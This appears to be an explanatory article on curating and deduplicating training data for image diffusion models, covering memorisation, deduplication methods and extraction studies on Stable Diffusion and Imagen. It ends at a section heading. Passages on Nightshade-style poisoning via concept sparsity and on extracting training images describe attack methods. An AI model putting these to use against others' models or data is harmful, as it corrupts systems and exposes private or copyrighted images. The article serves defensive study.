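# Dataset curation and deduplication against memorisation and data poisoning in image generators

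## Scraped training data and its two risks

An image generator makes pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Imagen are diffusion models, which are neural networks that learn to remove noise from images and make a new image by starting from pure noise. Developers train them on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images gathered from the open web, far more than anyone could look through. Dataset curation means choosing and cleaning these images, mostly automatically. Deduplication is the part of curation that finds groups of identical or near-identical images and keeps one from each.

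Training on scraped images carries two risks, memorisation and data poisoning. A picture that appears on thousands of web pages may enter the dataset thousands of times, and the model may then generate a near copy of it, which matters to its owner and anyone shown in it. Someone may also plant images to damage the model. Both risks depend on how much weight one source has in training, so the training procedure is explained first.

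### How a diffusion model learns

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) describes the training procedure. The training program takes an image from the training set, picks a random noise level *t* between 1 and *T* (*T* = 1,000 in the paper), and blends the image with random noise. The blend contains a little noise at low levels and is almost entirely noise at the highest. The network receives the blend and the level, and estimates the noise. The error is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. The program adjusts the network slightly to reduce this error, then repeats the process with another image. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the caption as an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text or an image so that similar items get similar lists.

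Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, write the quantity to minimise as an average over the *N* images of the training set. With the caption added, it reads:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\Big[\big\|\varepsilon-f_\theta\big(\sqrt{a_t}\,x_i+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,\;t,\;c_i\big)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $c_i$ its caption, $\varepsilon$ the noise, and $f_\theta$ the network with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. The number $a_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise level rises and sets how much of the image remains in the blend. For each image, the formula averages the squared error of the noise guess over all noise levels and all draws of noise. It then averages the results over the dataset, counting each entry once.

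*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible guess at the clean image under this formula is exactly a weighted average of the training images, with exponentially more weight on those closest to the noisy input. As the noise fades, nearly all the weight falls on a single image. A model that minimised the formula's average perfectly would therefore output only its training images.

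Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that the training time a model needs to produce good samples does not depend on the size of the dataset, while the time before it starts copying grows in proportion to dataset size. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, think this is most of the reason large models generally produce new images, since developers finish training long before copying would begin. Earlier experiments by Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, fit this pattern. Models trained on 300 and 3,000 photographs of faces produced full copies, while a model trained on the whole set of 30,000 produced only similar faces.

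Somepalli and colleagues also found clear copies in the output of Stable Diffusion, even though by that reasoning its training set of two billion images should have made it safe. This is partly because the number of entries in a web dataset is a poor guide to the number of different pictures in it.

### How a LAION-style dataset comes about

Stable Diffusion's training images came from lists published by LAION, an organisation that assembles open datasets. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they made the larger list. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and searched each page's code for images with alt text, the short description that browsers show when an image fails to load and screen readers read aloud. They paired each image with its alt text, downloaded the images, and dropped any pair with fewer than five characters of text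 or less than 5 KB of image data.

The team then applied the main filter, which used CLIP, a network that embeds images and texts in one space so that the similarity of two embeddings measures how well a caption fits its picture. They removed English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. This discarded about 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English captions and are known as LAION-2B. In *LAION-400M* (2021), Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues used a stricter cut-off of 0.3 for that earlier dataset, which they chose by looking at examples. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the same CLIP step as the main filter in DataComp, another large collection of captioned web images.

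LAION publishes a table in which each row holds an image's web address, caption, height and width, CLIP score, and automatic scores for watermarks and adult content. The images stay on their original hosts. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) give storage costs, privacy and copyright as the usual reasons for this arrangement. Anyone who wants to train on the images has to download each one from its host, possibly years after LAION first did so. These tables can also change. After LAION-5B was found to contain links to suspected child sexual abuse material, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs, as *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports.

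A CLIP score rates how well a single image matches its caption, so filtering by that score does not remove repeated copies of a picture if their captions fit. Schuhmann and colleagues removed duplicates from LAION-400M by matching web address and alt text, which left in copies of the same photograph hosted at different addresses.

Many pictures appear on the web more than once. A stock agency licenses one picture to hundreds of publishers, and poster shops, museums, encyclopaedias and blogs each host their own scan of the same famous painting. Repetition is worse in online shops, because several resellers of one product tend to use the manufacturer's photograph. *Large e-retailer image dataset for visual search and product classification* (2019) reports one picture that occurs 16,643 times in a retailer's catalogue of 12 million images, counting only exact copies of the file. *Déjà Vu* (2018)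 reports that the largest groups of duplicates in the full ImageNet collection, a labelled set of web photographs, were error images that hosts such as Flickr return when a picture is missing. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023) estimates that LAION-2B contains roughly 700 million duplicates, about a third of the dataset.

### Copying, overfitting and style

Here, memorisation means a model's ability to output a near copy of a particular training image. Nasr and colleagues define this using a distance between images and a threshold below which two images count as the same. They also count the image's near-duplicates in the training set, because copying an image that appears once differs from copying one that appears many times. Their definition is deliberately narrow. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a clearly recognisable one, but they did not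 count it as memorised because it was far from every training image. They add that new pictures of real people can also harm privacy.

Somepalli and colleagues, who note that no definition of memorisation is universally accepted, count an output as a replica if any object in it, in the foreground or the background, appears identically in a training image. A generated scene with one sofa copied from a training image would count as a copy under this definition but not under the first, so the two studies' rates of copying cannot be compared directly.

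Neither definition covers imitation of a style. A picture in the style of a living illustrator that matches none of the illustrator's works does not count as a copy, even if the illustrator objects. Somepalli and colleagues exclude style because judging it is subjective, because the law does not usually treat imitating it as infringement, and because many ordinary photographs have no definite style. Even specialists use these terms inconsistently. Nasr and colleagues, for example, describe the study by Somepalli and colleagues as mainly about "style copying".

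Overfitting is harder to separate from memorisation, and some theorists treat them as the same. A model is usually said to overfit when its error on training images keeps falling while its error on held-out images stops falling or rises. Diffusion models can overfit without copying training images. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) found in *Beyond Sample Copying* that strong image models remove noise from training images measurably better than from unseen ones, chiefly at middle noise levels, and that the gap widens with training, although the models still generate new pictures. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* that, for a simplified class of models, the training error can vanish without the outputs becoming copies of the training images.

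Copying can also occur without the usual warning sign, a rise in the error on held-out images. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained six models on sets of 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures. All but the model with the largest set ended up producing only copies, yet the held-out error fell throughout training, so a developer who tracked only that error would have missed the copying. Marion and Wu instead mark the start of memorisation at the point where the held-out error diverges from the training error. Both can be right, since a gap can open while both errors are still falling.

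Even the gap is a weak signal for web datasets, because a model may copy only a small part of the data. A few thousand memorised images would hardly change an average over two billion. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) describes a model trained on small photographs, with one subset duplicated. The model memorised the duplicated images but still produced new pictures from the rest.

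### Mistakes and poison

Web data contains many unintentional errors. In the collection that *Déjà Vu* examined, the most repeated real photograph showed a flower and had 72 different labels, partly because people disagreed about the species and partly because of mistakes. Alt text is no more reliable, and a CLIP filter removes only the worst mismatches between images and text.

Data poisoning means placing altered or mislabelled examples in training data to change what a model learns. A poisoned example can look exactly like an accident. A picture of a cat with a caption about a dog, for instance, may be either. Poisoning differs from accident in its purpose, which shows up in the pattern of examples. Carlini and colleagues note that large networks tolerate a great deal of random error, yet a minuscule amount of deliberate error can be enough to produce a mistake the attacker has chosen.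 *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason. Honest examples vary so much in wording, composition and content that their effects on the model partly cancel, and random mistakes also push it in different directions. Someone who designs poison can remove that variation, so that every example pushes the model the same way.

Poisoning would do the same damage to a model developer whether or not its purpose was malicious. Shan and colleagues propose it as a deterrent that artists and publishers could use against companies that scrape their work after being told not to.

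### What k copies do to the average

Suppose one image occurs *k* times among the *N* entries of a dataset, with the same caption each time. Write $\ell(x)$ for the mean error on image $x$. The training average then becomes:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\Big(k\,\ell(x_1)+\sum_{\text{other entries}}\ell(x_i)\Big)$$

Keeping *k* copies is thus the same as keeping one and multiplying its error by *k* (the factor 1/*N* is the same for every entry). *Efficient Augmentation via Data Subsampling* (2018) gives the case *k* = 2, where adding an unchanged copy of an example to the training set doubles its weight. The equality is exact for identical pairs and approximate for near-duplicates. If the copies have different captions, the picture still has *k* times the weight in total, but that weight is divided among the captions.

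An image with *k* copies in a dataset of *N* entries has a *k*/*N* share of the average, the same as a single image in a dataset of *N*/*k* entries. A picture with a thousand copies among two billion therefore has the same share as one picture among two million. Since small datasets are the ones that models copy, this may explain why models reproduce duplicated images first. However, Bonnaire's result about training time concerns whole datasets and does not prove this for single images.

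López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, tested the effect directly by training a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, after repeating 64 of the images between 2 and 800 times each. Of the 50,000 pictures the model then generated, 16,605, or about a third, were copies of those 64.

The weight grows in proportion to *k*, but its effects don't. López Amado and colleagues also measured how firmly the model stored each image, by finding the strongest noise setting at which the model, run repeatedly on its own output, still returned the picture. The typical value was 0.14 for images that occurred once and above 1 for images with eight copies or more. It rose by a factor of only 1.38 between eight copies and 800. The test used small images, so it cannot establish whether large models behave the same way. If they do, cutting 800 copies to eight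 would make the picture appear less often but leave it almost as firmly stored.

Captions further reduce the number of training images that influence the output. López Amado and colleagues show that, in the ideal model, a caption acts like a duplication count, raising the weight of the images that match it relative to all the others. When the prompt is about dragons, images with dragons in their captions shape the result, and the rest of the two billion have almost no effect.

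Poisoning depends on the share of a concept's training images that an attacker controls. Earlier attacks on image classifiers had needed to corrupt as much as a fifth of the training data, so a successful attack on a dataset of billions seemed unlikely. Shan and colleagues pointed out that an attacker only has to outweigh the clean images of one concept and closely related concepts. Any one concept has few such images, a property they call concept sparsity. For example, if someone plants 1,000 false dragon pictures in a dataset of a billion images that has 9,000 genuine ones, the false pictures make up one in a million of all the images but one in ten of the dragon pictures.

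The two risks need different remedies, however. Deduplication reduces *k* to one for a repeated picture, but it does not remove a thousand different pictures that all train the model on the same false association.

### Who controls what

Artists and photographers make the images, and hosts (shops, museums, picture agencies, social networks) put them online, often without giving the artist any say. Together they control the image file and the alt text. Once a list like LAION-5B is published, its captions are fixed, but whoever runs a host can still change the image files at the listed addresses.

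Dataset maintainers choose the source, filters and cut-offs, then compile and publish the list. They can drop entries from a later version but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. LAION passed much of the responsibility on to users when Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that LAION-5B was "not a finished data product" and recommended it for academic research only.

Model developers download the images and train on them. They choose which subset to use, whether to deduplicate it or rewrite its captions, and when to stop training. Stable Diffusion's developers used the English part of LAION-5B along with subsets that LAION had selected for high resolution and visual appeal. Maintainers filter the files served on the day of the crawl, but developers download from the same addresses later and may receive different files.

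## Finding duplicates among billions of images, 2022 to 2023

### Copied images in DALL·E 2

Early internal versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images exactly. In 2022 OpenAI described how its researchers traced these copies to duplicates in the training data, which consisted of hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet.

To measure the problem, the researchers took 50,000 prompts from the training set and had a model generate an image for each. They ranked the generated images by how closely they resembled the training images paired with their prompts, then checked the closest matches by hand. They found a few hundred true copies, less than 1% of the images generated.

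Almost all the copied images were simple vector graphics, which OpenAI thought were easy to memorise because they contain little information. They also had many near-duplicates in the training set. For example, one copied image was a drawing of a clock showing one o'clock, and the dataset also contained the same clock at two o'clock, three o'clock and so on. A search of the whole dataset confirmed that every copied image had near-duplicates, but this doesn't show how many images with near-duplicates the model never copied.

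The researchers then removed all but one image from each group of near-duplicates, which cut the dataset by almost a quarter. They worried that this would make the model worse, since many of the removed images differed in ways that mattered. A model might need pictures of the same clock at different hours to learn how clocks show the time. To test this, they trained two models with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the deduplicated version, and asked people to compare the results. The raters slightly preferred the model trained on the deduplicated data.

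When the researchers repeated the test with the same 50,000 prompts, the new model never reproduced the training image paired with the prompt. They also compared each output with the entire training set, in case the model had copied an image paired with a different prompt, and found no copies.

Finding no copies in 50,000 attempts is a strong result, but it doesn't rule out copying. If the prompts were a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as 6 in 100,000 (at that rate, a test of this size would find no copies about one time in twenty). In a dataset of 300 million captions, that would be 18,000 captions that produce a copy. The test also generated only one image per prompt, while the researchers who extracted images from deduplicated models in 2023 chose their prompts more carefully and tried each one many times.

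### Comparing 400 million images

The obvious way to find duplicates is to compare every image with every other, which means checking about *N*²/2 pairs for *N* images. OpenAI gave only a rough size for its dataset, but 400 million images would make 8 × 10¹⁶ pairs. A computer that checked a billion pairs per second would need two and a half years.

OpenAI's researchers reduced the work by first sorting the images into clusters, so that similar images mostly ended up together, and then comparing images only within each cluster. With *K* clusters of equal size, the number of pairs is:

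$$K\cdot\frac{(N/K)^2}{2}=\frac{N^2}{2K}$$

They used 1,024 clusters. For 400 million images, each cluster would hold about 390,000 images, and the number of pairs to compare would fall to about 8 × 10¹³. Real clusters vary in size, which raises this number somewhat. In a test on a small part of the data, this method found 85% of all duplicate pairs. It missed the other 15% because the two images were in different clusters.

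To find more of these, the researchers clustered the data five times, using a different random subset each time to set the boundaries between clusters, because a pair separated in one clustering may share a cluster in another. They then compared each image with every image that shared a cluster with it in any of the five. This takes at most 4 × 10¹⁴ comparisons, about 200 times fewer than checking every pair, and the imaginary computer would finish in less than five days. The method found 97% of the duplicate pairs.

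If the five clusterings had missed pairs independently, the chance of all five missing a given pair would have been 0.15⁵, or about 0.00008, and the search would have found over 99.9% of pairs. It actually missed 3%, about 400 times as many, so some pairs must be much harder to catch than others. For example, both of OpenAI's figures would fit if every clustering separated the same 3% of pairs and each clustering separated the others about one time in eight. A sixth or a tenth clustering would then add almost nothing. The difficult pairs are probably the least similar ones, such as a photograph and a heavily cropped version of it.

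A deduplication program can miss a matching pair and still remove the duplicate. If image A matches B and B matches C, the program can put all three in one group without comparing A with C. Pictures with hundreds of copies have many such links, so the duplicates that remain should mostly be of pictures with only two or three copies. But this linking can also group pictures that aren't alike, through a chain of small differences.

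### Weights that act like copies

OpenAI also increased the influence of some images, to offset a bias introduced by its filters. Before training, its researchers used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images, and set them to catch as many as possible. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were harmless. Afterwards, the word "woman" appeared 14% less often in the captions, while "man" appeared only 6% less often. Given the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data drew more men than women, and one trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

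The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had thinned out most. In OpenAI's example, a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog photos. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, twice as many cats as dogs remain. Doubling the training error of every dog photo restores the balance.

For the real dataset, they trained a small classifier to estimate the probability *p* that an image came from the unfiltered data rather than the filtered data. Each image then received the weight *p*/(1 − *p*), so an image with *p* = 0.8 had a weight of 4. They kept the classifier weak because a strong one might have learned the exact filtering rules instead of the broad categories the filters affected. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values.

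Weights this small are unlikely to cause copying by themselves, but they multiply any duplicates the search missed. For example, three remaining copies with a weight of 4 count as twelve.

### What each detector counts as a copy

A search for duplicates also needs a rule for deciding whether two images match. The simplest rule is to compare file hashes. A hash such as MD5 turns a file into a short code, and two files with the same code are almost certainly identical. But this method misses any copy that someone has edited or saved again. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, note that changing a single bit of a file is enough to prevent a match.

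A perceptual hash is a code for what an image looks like. The widely used pHash reduces an image to its coarsest patterns of light and dark and records them in 64 bits. Two images match if their hashes differ in only a few bits. Compression mostly affects fine detail, so it hardly changes the hash. In earlier tests that McKeown and Buchanan review, mirroring, rotating and cropping changed it much more. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a public training set of 104 million images, reports that the hashes of flipped, cropped or recoloured copies could differ as much as those of unrelated pictures, so no cut-off could separate the two.

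Perceptual hashes can also give different pictures the same code. McKeown and Buchanan tried six methods on a million photographs from Flickr. One method gave the same code to 5,527 photographs. pHash gave the same code to at most five, although it is known to have trouble with repeating patterns.

A looser cut-off would catch more altered copies, but it would also produce a huge number of false matches in a dataset as large as LAION-2B. For two unrelated images, each bit is about as likely to agree as to differ, like a coin toss. If the bits were also independent of one another, the number of unrelated pairs that differ in at most *d* of the 64 bits would be about:

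$$\frac{N^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{64}{j}$$

For 2.32 billion images and a cut-off of four bits, this comes to about 100,000 pairs. For ten bits, it's about 27 billion.

Comparing embeddings from a neural network can reveal copies that a hash misses. CLIP embeddings were convenient because LAION had already computed them to score the captions. However, CLIP learns to match pictures with descriptions, and its developers found two problems when they first used its embeddings to look for duplicates. Different objects that people would describe in the same way, such as two footballs or two flowers of the same species, had almost perfect similarity. Copies of one picture with a fine texture, such as fur or stripes, could have surprisingly low similarity if they had been resized with different methods. The developers eventually trained a separate network to recognise altered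 copies.

SSCD, an embedding built to detect copies, follows the same approach. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) count two images as copies only if they come from the same original picture. During training, a program makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping or blurring it, adding text or emoji, or mixing in part of another image. The network learns to give the two versions embeddings that are similar to each other and different from those of all other images. An extra term in the training loss pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbour among the other images.

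As Pizzi and colleagues strengthened this extra term, the network became better at detecting copies but worse at classifying images. A classifier benefits when all photographs of golden retrievers have similar embeddings, whereas a copy detector has to keep photographs of different dogs apart. This is probably also why CLIP merges the two footballs. Their benchmark had 50,000 test images, of which 10,000 were altered copies of pictures in a collection of a million. The extra term alone raised the average precision score from 33.0 to 50.4 out of 100. With more kinds of alteration in training and better-matched training images, SSCD reached 61.5, so even a specialised detector made many mistakes on this deliberately hard test.

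Somepalli and colleagues compared SSCD and CLIP with eight other embedding methods before looking for copies in Stable Diffusion's output. The scores below, also out of 100, come from five of their ten tests.

| What counts as a match | SSCD | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| An object or background pasted from one image into another | 67.0 | 20.4 |
| Two images that share one diagonal half | 99.9 | 47.5 |
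| Two images that share a small patch, with the rest generated | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| Different photographs of the same building in Paris | 45.8 | 68.9 |
| The same toy or product in different places | 53.5 | 73.2 |

CLIP's higher scores in the last two rows are a drawback for deduplication, because two photographs of the same building aren't copies. SSCD confuses such photographs less often. Pizzi and colleagues report that SSCD sometimes mistakes different photographs of a landmark for copies, is imprecise on images made up entirely of text, and can miss a copy that fills only a small part of a collage.

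Somepalli and colleagues explain that collages are difficult for any method that compares whole images using a single embedding for each. If a collage contains a car from one photograph and a tree from another, its embedding has to lie close to the embeddings of both photographs to match them. Those two embeddings must then also lie fairly close to each other, even though the photographs have nothing in common.

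Aubin and colleagues combined several detectors, starting with those that needed the least compute. Matching web addresses and pHash codes removed about 21.6 million images, and SSCD then found another 5.2 million duplicates. They treated two images as copies if their SSCD similarity was above 0.75, a threshold at which about 90% of matches are correct on SSCD's benchmark. Researchers who check generated images for copying usually set a lower threshold, about 0.5.

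### Deduplicating LAION-2B on a small machine

In 2023, Webster and colleagues estimated that LAION-2B contained roughly 700 million duplicates. Hashing the images would have meant downloading two billion files, which they avoided by using the CLIP embeddings that LAION had published. The embeddings they used for their highest count still take up almost 5 terabytes, with 1,024 numbers for each of 2.32 billion images and two bytes per number.

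To compress the embeddings, they first trained a small network to reduce the 1,024 numbers to 128 while keeping similar images close together. They then split the 128 numbers into four pieces and replaced each piece with a one-byte code for the closest of 256 standard pieces. At four bytes per image, the whole dataset comes to about 9 GB. They also sorted the images into 65,536 clusters, so each search only had to look through the closest clusters. The whole search ran on a machine with 32 GB of memory and took several days.

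Compression makes the distances between images less reliable. The program measures the distance from image *x* to the compressed version of image *y*, written *d*(*x*, *y*). Because the compressed version has lost some detail, even the distance from an image to its own compressed version, *d*(*x*, *x*), isn't zero. This error also varies between clusters, so a fixed cut-off would be too strict for some images and too loose for others. Webster and colleagues therefore used an adaptive threshold and marked *y* as a duplicate of *x* if the two distances differed by less than 1%:

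$$\frac{|d(x,x)-d(x,y)|}{d(x,x)}<0.01$$

This works because copies of a picture compress to the same code, so they are all equally far from *x*, even if that distance is large.

The search marked 682 million images as duplicates, and two other versions of the method marked 625 million and 640 million. Webster and colleagues checked 100,000 marked images against their supposed duplicates using the uncompressed embeddings, and 91% passed. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, the search wrongly marked about 60 million images. The check relied on CLIP, so it may also have accepted some images that were only similar, although the researchers chose a strict cut-off and inspected examples. They also expected to miss some duplicates, because they aimed to find many quickly.

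Webster (2023) later reported in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* that around 500 million of these duplicates were identical files. A plain MD5 hash would have found roughly 70% of the duplicates with practically no false matches. LAION's maintainers had downloaded every image to compute its CLIP score, so they could have hashed the files then with very little extra computation. Anyone with only the published list needed Webster's method or a very large download.

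### Removing images that are alike in meaning

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) designed SemDeDup mainly to make training faster, rather than to prevent copying. They argued that a model learns little from an image that closely resembles those it has already seen. Their method looks for what they call semantic duplicates, such as versions of one picture with different margins, crops or colours. With a looser cut-off, it also removes pictures that share only a subject, such as photographs of different golden retrievers in different parks.

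SemDeDup computes a CLIP embedding for each image and sorts the images into 50,000 clusters. It then compares all the images within each cluster and groups those whose similarity is above a chosen cut-off. From each group, it keeps the image least typical of its cluster. It ignores the captions, so the model also loses the description of each removed image.

Abbas and colleagues applied this method to LAION-440M, a filtered part of LAION-2B. At a similarity cut-off of 0.97, half of the images had at least one match. The dataset contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag and 318,000 copies of an icon that reads "Image not found". Removing duplicates at a cut-off of 0.999 left 80% of the images, 0.93 left 63%, and 0.876 left half.

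They then trained new CLIP models on the reduced datasets and tested how well these recognised images. With half the data, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 68.7% to 68.3%, and training took half as long. The search used less than 1% of the computing time needed to train on the full dataset. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on LAION-400M and got a similar result. Cutting the dataset to 200 million images lowered average accuracy on six tests from 51.1% to 50.7%.

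When SemDeDup removed more images, leaving 100 million, average accuracy in the tests by Mayilvahanan and colleagues dropped to 43.7%. Another set of 100 million, which they had chosen for its similarity to the test images, reached 50.7%. That selection had an unfair advantage, but it shows that the loss depended on which images SemDeDup removed as well as how many.

Deduplication can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some subjects. When Abbas and colleagues kept 63% of the data, average accuracy over 24 tasks rose, with a gain of 15.3 percentage points on handwritten digits, but accuracy on a set of aerial and satellite images fell by 6.4 points. Slyman et al. (2024), in *FairDeDup*, found that SemDeDup could also worsen social biases in CLIP models. They changed the method to reduce this effect, and their version did better on two fairness benchmarks without losing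 accuracy on the usual CLIP tests.

These tests are less informative about copying. Abbas and colleagues tried between 10,000 and 70,000 clusters and found little difference in accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure how many duplicates the search missed. Smaller clusters split up more duplicate pairs, and Abbas and colleagues used one clustering where OpenAI had used five. A few missed duplicates hardly matter if the goal is to save time, but a generator may later copy those images.

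CLIP also only has to recognise images, while a generator has to draw them, so a generator may need some of the variety that SemDeDup removes. OpenAI's comparison of two generators is more relevant, but its researchers removed only near-duplicates, about a quarter of the data. Developers of generators have still adopted clustered search, including Stability AI for Stable Diffusion 3. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes a version of SemDeDup for video with 10,000 clusters, which removed about 30% of the training data and kept the highest-resolution video from each group.

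## Extraction attacks test deduplication, 2023

The test in OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* found no copies after deduplication, but it used each prompt only once. In January 2023, Nasr and colleagues published a far more persistent search. They tried to recover training images from finished models by prompting them and checking the output, a method called extraction.

### When an output counts as extracted

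Nasr and colleagues measured the distance between two images *a* and *b* pixel by pixel:

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the colour values of the two images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *d* is the number of values (786,432 for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels). Identical images have a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is 1. A medium-quality JPEG copy of a picture has a distance of about 0.02 from the original.

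A training image is extractable if someone who doesn't have it can get the model to output an image within a chosen distance of it. The cut-off for Stable Diffusion was 0.15. Given the name "Ann Graham Lotz", the model produced a portrait at a distance of 0.031 from a photograph in its training set. A generated picture of Barack Obama was more than 0.3 from every training image, so it didn't count as memorised.

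For each extracted image, the researchers also counted the training images within a distance of 0.1, a number they call *k*. This count includes copies that differ in compression or slightly in brightness, but it probably misses many cropped or shifted copies, whose pixels no longer line up. A low *k* is more serious for privacy because it means the model has stored a picture that appeared in only one or a few versions in the training data. Copying is less surprising when *k* is high, but it can still infringe copyright.

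### Searching Stable Diffusion and Imagen

The main target was Stable Diffusion 1.4. Nasr and colleagues give its training set as 160 million images, apparently a selected subset of LAION-2B. Trying every caption would have taken too much computation, so they concentrated on images with many near-duplicates, which earlier research had found much easier to extract. They compared CLIP embeddings to find these images, chose the 350,000 most duplicated, and generated 500 pictures from the caption of each, or 175 million in all.

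The researchers then looked for captions that kept producing the same picture. Each generation starts from different noise, so an ordinary prompt gives a different result each time, and a model that keeps returning almost the same picture has probably memorised it. Their program flagged a caption if at least ten of its 500 pictures were all nearly identical to one another. Requiring groups of ten gave fewer false alarms than looking for matching pairs. Many unrelated pictures seemed alike because they shared a plain grey background, so the program divided each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance between the two corresponding tiles that matched worst.

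This test requires the training images' captions but not the images themselves. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that extraction methods have generally depended on captions, access to the training set or filtering huge numbers of outputs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed the captions were known, to measure the worst case.

The researchers compared the flagged pictures with the training images and found 94 within the cut-off. They also inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked pictures by eye and found 13 more near copies, for a total of 107 (109 in the first version of the paper). Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject, 17% showed products for sale, and 14% were logos or posters. About a third came with an explicit copyright notice restricting their use. Several had a licence that allows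 reuse if the creator is credited, but the model reproduces the picture without the credit.

Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-duplicates among the 160 million training images. A hundred copies are less than a millionth of that dataset, so an image can be memorised even if its copies make up a tiny share of it.

The search design accounts for part of this link with duplication. The researchers tried only the captions of heavily duplicated images, so they would have missed most copies of pictures that occur once or twice in the dataset. Their rate of about one extracted image per 3,700 captions is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the dataset.

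To test images without duplicates, "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" used outliers, the images whose CLIP embeddings lay farthest from their 1,000 nearest neighbours. Attempts to extract 10,000 of these from Stable Diffusion all failed. This is limited evidence of safety, because at the rate found for duplicated images, 10,000 captions would yield only about three copies on average, and none about 7% of the time.

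Imagen, a larger Google model that wasn't public, gave a different result. The researchers extracted 3 of 500 outlier images, each of which appeared only once in the training set. Deduplication therefore could not have prevented these copies. The researchers think Imagen memorised more because it was larger and had trained for longer on fewer images.

They also extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in Imagen's training set, and concluded that Imagen copied at a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion. But the two rates aren't comparable, because the Stable Diffusion test used 350,000 captions and so included many images much further down the duplication ranking. The tests on outlier images give a fairer comparison. Imagen copied 3 of the 500 tried, and Stable Diffusion copied none of 10,000.

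### Deduplicating CIFAR-10

Attacks on finished models can't show what deduplication would have changed, so Nasr and colleagues trained their own models on CIFAR-10. They started with 16 models, each trained on a random half of the dataset's 50,000 photographs, and generated about a million images in total. These models took no captions, so the researchers had to compare every generated image with the whole training set.

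A fixed cut-off didn't work for such small pictures. Even at a strict distance of 0.05, nearly all the matches were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble many training images without copying any of them. The researchers instead used a relative distance between a generated image $\hat{x}$ and its closest training image $x$:

$$\frac{\ell_2(\hat{x},x)}{\tfrac12\cdot\text{mean distance from }\hat{x}\text{ to its 50 closest training images}}$$

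A generated picture counted as a copy if it was much closer to one training image than to almost all the others. A blue sky 0.06 from its closest match isn't suspicious if dozens of other skies are equally close, but another generated picture was a copy because it was 0.07 from its closest match and more than 0.2 from almost everything else. By this measure, the models had copied 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the dataset.

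The researchers removed 5,275 near-duplicates with a standard image comparison tool, retrained the model and generated another million images. They found 986 copied training images, 23% fewer than in the original test. That test had counted duplicated pictures only once, so the drop isn't simply due to having fewer files to match.

Most of the copying therefore didn't depend on duplicates the tool could find. CIFAR-10 is so small that a model sees every photograph many times during training, even one that occurs only once in the dataset. Removing duplicates also slightly encourages copying, because each of the remaining 44,725 images gets a 12% larger share of the training average. The researchers expected deduplication to help much more with large web datasets, where copying was more closely tied to duplication. The exact figure of 23% deserves some caution, because their short account of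 the test mentions one retrained model, while the original count came from sixteen.

Another experiment suggests that even a few remaining duplicates can affect how well a model learns an image. The researchers added images of random noise to the training set different numbers of times, then measured how much better the model had learned them than similar images left out of training. Some of the added images reached the highest possible score when inserted only twice. Random noise is an extreme case, and the score doesn't show that the model would output these images.

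Some images also seem easier to memorise, whatever the model. A GAN, an older type of image generator, copied 361 training images after training on half of CIFAR-10. The diffusion models also copied 244 of those images. If the models had memorised images at random, only about ten would have overlapped. The researchers couldn't explain why these images were vulnerable.

Extraction also reveals only part of what a model retains about its training data, so a failed attempt does not prove that the model has forgotten an image. In a membership test, someone who already has an image tries to find out whether the model trained on it by checking how well the model removes noise from it. On CIFAR-10, one such test recognised 71% of the training images while wrongly including 1% of the others. Its success rate rose from 7% early in training to nearly 100% as the models improved.

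### Training with a privacy guarantee

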